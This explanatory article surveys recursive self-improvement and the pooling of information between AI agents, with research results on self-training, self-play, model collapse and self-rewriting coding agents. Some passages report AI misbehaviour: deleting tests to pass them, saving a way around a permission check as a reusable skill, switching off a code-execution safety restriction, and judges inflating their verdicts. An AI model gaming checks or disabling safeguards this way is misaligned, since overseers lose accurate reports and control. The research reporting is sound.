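# Recursive self-improvement and the pooling of information between agents as routes to more capable AI

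## What does it mean for AI systems to improve themselves, or to pool what they know?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or helps to build its successor, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next one. Information integration, or pooling, is a process in which several AI systems combine the different facts they hold to reach a judgement that none could reach from its own facts. Researchers discuss both as ways for AI to become more capable without people designing every advance. Unlike self-improvement, pooling can produce a better answer without changing any of the systems.

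### Models, agents and tests

Most experiments on either idea now use language models, which are programs that take in text and predict what comes next, a fragment at a time. A model's predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training sets these weights. Software runs the model on a vast amount of text, measures its prediction errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Later rounds of training reward the model for work that people want, such as a correct proof. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI, describes this as the current recipe and lists continual learning among the things it still lacks. So an ordinary model is no more capable after a day's work than before it, unless a person or program stores the results.

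*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" only for a system that pursues a goal in a loop. The system observes the current state, acts (for example, by running a program or searching files), checks the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The code that makes the loop possible is called the harness, and it holds the model's instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Because a harness is ordinary text and code, an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness without a training run.

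Improvement also needs a standard of "better", which an evaluator supplies. An evaluator is anything that scores a piece of work, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a person with a marking scheme. An agent can sometimes raise its score without achieving what the score stands for, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent assigned to make failing tests pass can delete the tests. The usual guard is a held-out test, made up of tasks that played no part in choosing which changes to keep. It exposes a system that has only fitted itself to the tasks used for that choice, but it is less effective against a flaw that both tests share, such as a judge that prefers long answers.

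### One round of the loop

A self-improvement loop repeats three steps: an improver proposes a change, an evaluator tests it, and the loop keeps or drops it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this formally. The system's state at round *t*, written *S*ₜ, has three parts: the computing base it runs on, the stored material around the model (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and the weights. The improver proposes a set of candidate changes, selection picks one of them, Δ, and the next state is *S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₜ, Δ), where *F* applies the change. The formula requires only that Δ was selected, so *S*ₜ₊₁ may be no better than *S*ₜ.

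How much self-improvement can matter depends on what the system changes. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs drafts a fix, runs the tests, reads the failure and tries again. This revision changes only one answer. The agent keeps nothing from it when the task ends, so it starts on the next bug exactly as it started on this one.

An agent can also save what it learns as a note in its memory, a reusable tool or an edit to its harness. A developer might train the model on its successful fixes, which stores the improvement in the weights. These changes carry over to later work, whether they are good or bad. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it without saving anything. The other saves it as a skill, scores well and uses it again, and a model later trained on this work may learn the same shortcut.

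A loop can also change the improver itself, meaning the instructions for deciding what to try next, the search procedure, or the model that writes the proposals. It can change the evaluator too, as when the agent writes harder tests or a training run updates the model that acts as judge. Loops sometimes need new evaluators, since a test that every version passes no longer separates good changes from useless ones. But then no fixed standard outside the loop defines "better". Gong and colleagues warn that if a judge learns from work it has already approved, its blind spots may grow from round to round. The main distinction Chen and colleagues draw is between loops that use a fixed outside evaluator and loops that rewrite their own standard. Nearly all the papers in their survey study loops with a fixed evaluator.

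### Why the improver matters most

A loop is recursive only if the improver itself gets better. Suppose an improver finds one useful change a week. If it never gets better, it finds 52 in a year, however good the product becomes. If each change also makes the improver 2% faster, the first still takes a week, but the 52nd takes about two and a half days, and all 52 arrive within 33 weeks. If this continued without limit, infinitely many changes would fit into 51 weeks. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real, finite systems, frictions usually reduce the rate long before that, so the curve becomes S-shaped.

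Research also tends to get harder once the easy discoveries are made. If each change takes 3% more work than the last but makes the improver only 2% faster, progress slows even though the loop is recursive. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is an example of a self-reinforcing loop whose gains level off. Its neural network guides a search through possible moves, the search finds better moves than the network would pick unaided, and the network is trained to imitate the search. The better network then makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way without any change to its design, and Genewein and colleagues cite it both as a model of bootstrapping and as an example of diminishing returns.

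Other authors draw the same distinction. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on machines in the physical world, uses "self-improvement" for a system that raises its own task performance and "recursive" for one that also updates the procedure by which it improves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts an older three-level scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, as in a computer virus that rewrites its code without getting better at anything. The next is weak recursive self-improvement, which tunes performance within a fixed framework until returns run out. The highest is strong recursive self-improvement, in which the system improves its ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest level.

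It is hard to tell from outside whether a language model has become better at improving itself or only better at other tasks, because the same model is often both the improver and the system being improved. A model that gets better at writing code may get better at rewriting its own harness, or it may only get better at fixing other people's bugs. Determining which has happened requires a separate experiment.

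### Good's argument and the seed AI

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

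Good's argument concludes more than its premises support. A machine that beats every human designer can build better machines than humans can, but it may not be able to build one better than itself, and the argument doesn't establish how large any further improvement would be. If the improvements shrink with each step, self-improvement still happens, but no explosion follows. The argument also doesn't require a single program rewriting its own code, though readers tend to picture one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as a claim about feedback in technological development, which can run through many agents, people, automated evaluators and computers at once.

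Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a lower starting point: a "seed AI" that need not surpass anyone at first. It must be able to improve its own intelligence, by changing its architecture as well as by learning new material. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to 2007 writings by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularizing it.

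### One term, several meanings

Companies now define recursive self-improvement quite differently, so whether it has begun depends on the definition used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies it to AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI", and finds early signs of that in existing systems. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. This looks like early recursive self-improvement under OpenAI's definition, but it does not meet Anthropic's.

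OpenAI has since used the phrase in both ways. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) refers to "progress toward RSI" and separately to "full RSI", which the company says it does not yet know how to reach safely; people there still set the research priorities. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a broad view in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), saying that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the opposite complaint, that agents carrying out engineers' requests are a long way from agents running the whole effort. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy" recursive self-improvement, in which AI researchers replace human ones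 and build other, better AI, from "hard" recursive self-improvement, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

Much of this dispute conflates two properties that can occur separately. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns who chooses and carries out the revisions, from effectiveness, which concerns what the revisions achieve. A program that tunes a model's settings all night by a fixed search rule is autonomous but not recursive. A laboratory has a recursive loop with people at every stage if its engineers use each model to build the next, and each takes less time to build than the last. The broad definition is too inclusive because a single speed-up from a good coding tool satisfies it even if nothing compounds, while the narrow one would exclude a compounding loop that involves people. Autonomy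 still matters, partly because people are slow. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the process speeds up as AI does more of it.

### Pooling what different agents hold

Information integration means combining what different agents know to reach a conclusion that none of them could reach alone. For example, two friends go to a concert. One has read that it ends at 10.15, and the other has read that the last train home leaves at 10. Neither can work out that they will need a lift without hearing from the other. Information integration works the same way for AI agents.

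Pooling information differs from both voting and dividing up work. If ten agents read the same page and answer the same question, a majority vote can cancel out random errors, but the group has no fact that a single agent lacked. Ten agents can also read ten documents faster than one can, but this saves time whether or not anyone combines what the documents contain. Genewein and colleagues attribute the strength of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes with specialisation. They observe that specialisation in AI groups is often superficial, and that efficiency gains often come from the parallel work.

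Pooling, then, adds something only if the agents differ, and they commonly differ in four ways. They may have different data. For example, a hospital's agent may have access to patient records that an insurer's agent does not. They may have different tools, so that one runs simulations while another searches a library. They may have different context, which is the text a model is working from, including its instructions and whatever it has read so far. Two copies of one model differ in this way once one has read a contract and the other has read a set of emails. Finally, agents may run on different models, whose weights differ because they were trained differently.

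Giving models different context is the easiest way to make them differ, but also the most superficial. Copies of one model share the same weights, so even when they read different things, they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. These correlated errors make agreement between copies weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

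AI agents can share what they know in ways that people can't. A person has to put their knowledge into words and hope the listener follows, whereas an AI system's stored experience can be copied whole to another system. Copies of one model can even average the changes that training makes to their weights. When sharing is this easy, sometimes one agent should simply hold all the facts. The case for a group is strongest when the material is too much for one model's context or its owners won't release it. Some researchers hold that intelligence is social by nature, but pooling can be useful whether or not they are right.

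### Two of four routes beyond human level

*From AGI to ASI* considers both mechanisms together. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers might keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or they might find a new paradigm to replace the current way of building AI. Large collectives of agents might become much more capable than their members, or AI might speed up AI research in a recursive loop. The routes do not exclude one another, and progress on one may help the rest.

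The collective and recursive routes overlap in the paper's account of recursion, which borrows three processes from human evolution. "Genetic" improvement works on code and designs, including chips. "Memetic" improvement works through reusable products of thought, such as proofs, tools and training data, which later systems can use or learn from. "Cooperative" improvement works through division of labour. Agents specialise, which saves resources, and those resources support more agents and finer specialisation. In the paper's example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food, even with every textbook available. A group of agents could therefore pool what its members know and also improve as a group over time. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against cooperative improvement mattering much for AI.

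They are no more definite about recursion in general, saying that capabilities could explode, level off fairly soon, or do anything in between. What they call the evaluation problem could plausibly slow progress. Nobody yet has a reliable way to score general intelligence above human level that can improve as fast as the systems it scores, and without one a self-improvement loop may stall or degenerate. Of the four routes, only scaling has a past record to extrapolate from.

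## Can a model get better by training on what it produces itself?

In self-training, developers train a model further on its own output. Usually, the model writes several solutions to each problem in a set, a filter removes those that seem wrong, and a training run adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more solutions like the ones that remain. Developers then repeat these steps with the new model.

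A model can learn from its own text because its answers vary, so a filter can select the correct ones for training. Software picks each fragment of an answer partly at random, so the model may solve a problem on only two attempts out of ten. Training on those two successes makes success more common.

### Where the filter comes from

The simplest filter checks the model's final answers against known correct ones. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write out its reasoning and a final answer, then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. People have to supply the answers but not the worked solutions. Faulty reasoning can still pass this filter, because a solution can reach the right answer by luck or through two mistakes that cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*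 (2026) calls the compounding of these faulty steps over rounds of training "drift", and proposes an automatic check on the reasoning as well as the answer.

Many tasks have no answer key, so the model may have to judge its own answers. In the self-rewarding method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model writes responses, scores them, and then trains to prefer the ones it scored higher. A single verdict is unreliable, so *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had the model judge each answer many times and kept only those it judged correct often enough. Raising that threshold made the filter more accurate. One round of training also made a model with 4 billion weights a better judge of answers, which is a small step towards recursion because the better judge can select the data for the next round.

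### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the model also writes the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. The system checks the answer by running the code, not by relying on the model's judgment of its own work.

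The reward for proposing a puzzle depends on how often the model can solve it. If the model succeeds on a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − *s*, but a puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore gains most by proposing puzzles that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. As it improves, old puzzles earn little or nothing, which pushes it towards harder ones.

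Zhao and colleagues trained a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, using no problems written by people. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Although the model practised only on code, most of the gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight version and 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight one. A Llama model from Meta with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, so the method depends a good deal on the starting model.

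Running code can settle whether a programming answer is right, but most questions have no such test. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried self-play on mathematics problems in ordinary language. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The Challenger gets the most reward when half of the answers match the most common one, and loses reward for repeating itself. From 8,000 candidate questions per round, the system keeps those where between three and seven of the ten answers match, and trains the Solver to give the most common answer.

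This worked at first. The *R-Zero* project page gives the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model as 42.6 before training and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after one, two and three rounds. Meanwhile, Huang and colleagues checked samples of 200 questions per round against the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, and found that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. With further rounds, performance declined at every model size they tried. The smallest model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-weight model after three.

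Falling label accuracy is a likely cause of the decline, although the experiment did not isolate it. As the Challenger's questions got harder, the Solver's majority vote was correct less often. Running a program avoids this problem because the result is as reliable for hard puzzles as for easy ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) takes an intermediate approach to questions of fact. Its proposer and solver train each other without human-written questions but use an outside search engine.

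### Checking has to be more reliable than generating

All these loops need a checker that does better than the model's own first attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) expresses this condition in terms of accuracy, requiring that an answer the checker picks from several be right more often than a single answer from the model. The difference between these two accuracies is the generation-verification gap.

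Such a gap can improve a model quickly. Suppose a model answers 30% of problems correctly, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the answers it keeps are right. If the next model is trained on these answers and reproduces the mix exactly, its accuracy is also about 66%. Repeating the process with the same checker gives a third model with an accuracy of about 90%.

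Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 90/20, or 4.5. In this idealised case, even a poor checker helps if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, the ratio never changes and the model learns nothing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in real models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They generated 128 answers to each question, had a model judge them, and compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of the whole set. On trivia questions the gap was close to zero. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model got 41% right, and filtering added less than a third of a percentage point. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against.

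By contrast, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26% on small Sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve. But Qwen2 models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained practically nothing. A model can lack the skill to check a task even when the task is easy to check in principle.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics, the gap also shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports a similar plateau, even though its checkers generally did better than its solvers. Song and colleagues also warn that part of a rise in score may come from a model learning the answer format the benchmark expects, which they saw in two of their own models. This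 might also explain some of the gains from self-play, which often starts with models that have had little practice at following instructions.

### Errors that the checker cannot catch

The calculation above assumed that the checker would keep catching 80% of wrong answers. But in each round, the next model trains on the wrong answers that got past the checker and learns to produce more of them. Suppose 5 of every 100 original answers are errors that always pass, perhaps because they look like standard textbook solutions. The checker treats all other answers as before.

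| Round | Right answers | Errors it can catch | Errors that always pass | Share it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 65% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 29% | 11% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 8% | 16% | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 2% | 18% | 90% |
| 4 | 79% | under 1% | 20% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 93% |
| 17 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks near 80% in the third round and then falls. Each round, the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers but never rejects the hidden errors, so these gradually become more common. The share of answers it accepts keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracked only that figure would think the model was steadily improving.

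Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this kind of divergence in an experiment. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw. After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The divergence therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than from a flaw in the training method.

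Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after the self-play training. Zhou showed the answers to a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training had taken effect and 65% afterwards. Using the panel as the reward during training didn't help, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The three judges made correlated errors even though their weights differed.

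Making the judge solve the problem before assessing the answer did help. A judge told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing its own answer first made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong. When Zhou used a judge that solved the problems itself as the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

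Zhou deliberately made the experiment harsh by having the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason, it got 84% of answers right before self-play, and the final gap between the judge's verdict and the truth was only about 9 points. In a repeat with Google's Gemma model, two runs out of five showed no inflation. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on problems that a model mostly fails, which are also the problems where a self-improvement loop has the most to gain.

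### Model collapse and how to avoid it

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output, round after round, can decline in quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that rare phrases can be lost through sampling. Suppose a model uses some phrase once in every thousand sentences on average. A sample of a thousand sentences has about a 37% chance of not containing it. If the phrase is missing, a model that copies the sample exactly will never use it. Small errors also build up, because each model learns to reproduce its predecessor's mistakes.

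*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering a model's output could stop the model from getting worse when retrained on it. The researchers trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own pictures for 40 rounds. Without a filter, the pictures degraded badly. With a filter that kept the most realistic tenth, they became much sharper. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the best generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real pictures.

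However, the filter in that successful run had learned from the 60,000 real pictures, so it passed on information that the generator had never seen. Filters trained on fewer pictures gave smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outside verification helps, but it doesn't show that a model can improve without limit using only what it already knows.

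Yi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified mathematical analysis. The checker has its own estimate of the quantities the model is trying to learn, and it accepts data that roughly fit that estimate. They prove that each round of filtering and retraining shrinks the model's expected distance from the checker's estimate by a constant factor, apart from random noise that fades as the samples grow. Early rounds usually help because they remove random errors. In the long run, the model converges to the checker's estimate, including any errors in it. The proof covers only linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships, but the image experiment followed the same course.

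Another defence is to add each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, or to mix in fresh real data. In the mathematical model, adding enough data each round keeps the error within bounds, but only the checker can produce lasting improvement. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on a constant amount of filtered output per round improved and then got worse, while those trained on a growing amount mostly kept improving.

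A little human data can also steady self-play. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added human-written examples to R-Zero. The Challenger used them as a guide for writing questions, and the Solver trained on them. An 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 49.9 on a range of reasoning tests before training, 53.7 after ordinary R-Zero and 56.7 after R-Zero with about 11,600 human examples. Training on the full set of 232,000 examples gave a slightly lower average, 56.0. With a 4-billion-weight model, however, training on the full set gave an average 3.6 points higher than R-Zero with human examples. The human examples delayed R-Zero's plateau, but Yu and colleagues do not show that the examples removed it.

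### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 use a method similar to these loops, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic test marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. This raises scores, sometimes by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or only become more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. If it has only become more reliable, this kind of loop will stop producing improvements once the model consistently solves the problems that the original model solved occasionally.

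Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Now suppose training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

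Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

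Yue and colleagues also found that the original model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. Six versions of the training method gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's output, did widen the range of problems the learning model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, drew out abilities the model already had.

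The opposing argument is that pass@k gives credit for guessing. In some mathematics competitions every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have more than a one in five chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every value of *k*. The paper also reports that the better reasoning appears early in training and carries over to new problems.

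This objection weakens the mathematics results but does not invalidate them. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. In this small sample, at least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The objection applies less to programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the original models overtook the trained ones there too. For the models in this study, the evidence suggests that training mainly improved reliability. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

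The standard method struggles to go further because it needs successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training allows eight, all eight will fail more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs added structure to get past this point, and that a curriculum can supply it. Its test is whether problems that the original model could not solve, even with many attempts, become solvable with the same number of attempts after training.

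The line between greater reliability and new ability is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. Although it has learned no new kind of step, it can now do a task that the original model could not have completed with any realistic amount of sampling.

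## Can an agent rewrite its own code and become better at its work?

An agent can improve by editing its harness, the code around the model. Training the model is another route, but it takes a lot of computing power and changes the model's weights in ways that nobody can read. A person can inspect an edit to the harness, and the agent can undo it. The agent still needs a way to tell whether an edit helps. The first rigorous design for a self-rewriting program required a proof of this, but the systems researchers have built since then rely on tests.

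### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired the design.

The program has two parts. One works on the task, using any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the outside world, and a utility function. Typically, utility is the total reward that the program can expect from now until the end of its life:

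*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time step, *T* is the last step, and E is the expected value. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. If it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement may include a new proof searcher, so the machine can rewrite the part that finds improvements as well as the rest of its code.

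If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite. Before it accepts a rewrite, it must therefore prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. This requirement let Schmidhuber prove that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

However, the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some good rewrites would never qualify even with unlimited computing power. Realistic limits on computing rule out far more. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and for an agent built on a language model, proof is hopeless in practice because nobody can write axioms that predict how billions of weights will respond to a new instruction. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and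 colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems sure to help a coding agent but may suit one setup and confuse an agent in another.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a score in place of the proof. Their improver is a short program that takes a task, a first attempt at it and a language model, and returns a better attempt. The starting version asks the model for several improved attempts, scores them and returns the best.

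An improver is itself a program, so it can take its own code as the attempt to be improved. If *I*₀ is the starting improver and *L* the language model, then each later improver is

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

where *û* is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. Scoring one candidate improver therefore means running it on all of those tasks.

With OpenAI's GPT-4, the improvers got better over one to three rounds at a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five kinds of task not used in its development. It beat the starting improver on all five. The average score rose from 21% to 75% on random logic puzzles (3-SAT), but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a scheduling-like assignment problem. The improver had become better at solving short algorithmic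 problems, at least. GPT-4 had proposed well-known search strategies, such as keeping several good solutions instead of one.

The same loop made things worse with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs produced an improvement of 3% or more, and average performance fell. The model often proposed sensible ideas but implemented them badly. An agent below a certain level of coding skill therefore damages its own code more than it improves it.

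Tests can also be wrong in ways that proofs cannot. In an early version of STOP, the scoring code was written for answers in an array of a particular shape. One generated program returned a different shape, and its reported accuracy was over 1,000%. In a separate check, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction on running code in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements, usually with a comment about efficiency.

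### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept one improver at a time, so a bad change could harm every later version. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of every working version. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score, even if that score is lower than its parent's.

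Zhang and colleagues ran this process for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the selection tasks overstated the improvement. The gains came from practical changes, such as viewing a file by line instead of all at once, or making several attempts and having a model choose between them.

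In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that improved agents were also better at making improvements. In another, the system had no archive and always built on the latest version, so a poor change made later improvements harder. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

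The design assumes that a better coder is also a better self-improver, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. This is plausible but not always true. An agent's own benchmark score is an unreliable guide to how well its descendants will perform, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes, estimates an agent's promise from its descendants' performance instead. A high benchmark score can also fail to predict good performance in real use. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

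### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could not edit the human-written routine that turned its failures into an instruction for its next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite the program, including its own code.

This made the method usable outside coding, where skill at the task is little evidence of skill at rewriting code. Zhang and colleagues tried it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and on designing reward functions for training a simulated robot. They ran each method five times and report medians. On held-out tests, the paper-review score rose from 0 to 0.71 and the robot score from 0.06 to 0.37. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to these tasks reached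 0.59 and 0.35, but the differences were not statistically significant. The first agent scored 0 in paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To separate the two parts, they held the meta agent fixed while allowing 50 rounds of changes to the task agent.

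| What they transferred | Median gain on the new task after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes the improvements. In a swap test, an earlier and a later meta agent ran from the same starting point with the same budget, and the later one clearly did better. It had acquired habits that are useful for any task, such as recording scores across versions and writing notes on what had gone wrong. According to one stored note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

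Still, the earlier improver was easy to beat. It was deliberately minimal, and on this task too the starting agent scored 0 because of its output format. The advantage also faded when both sets of runs could keep rewriting their meta agents. After 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference. The swap test shows that a loop can turn a poor improver into a decent one, but Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

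### How AIDE² works

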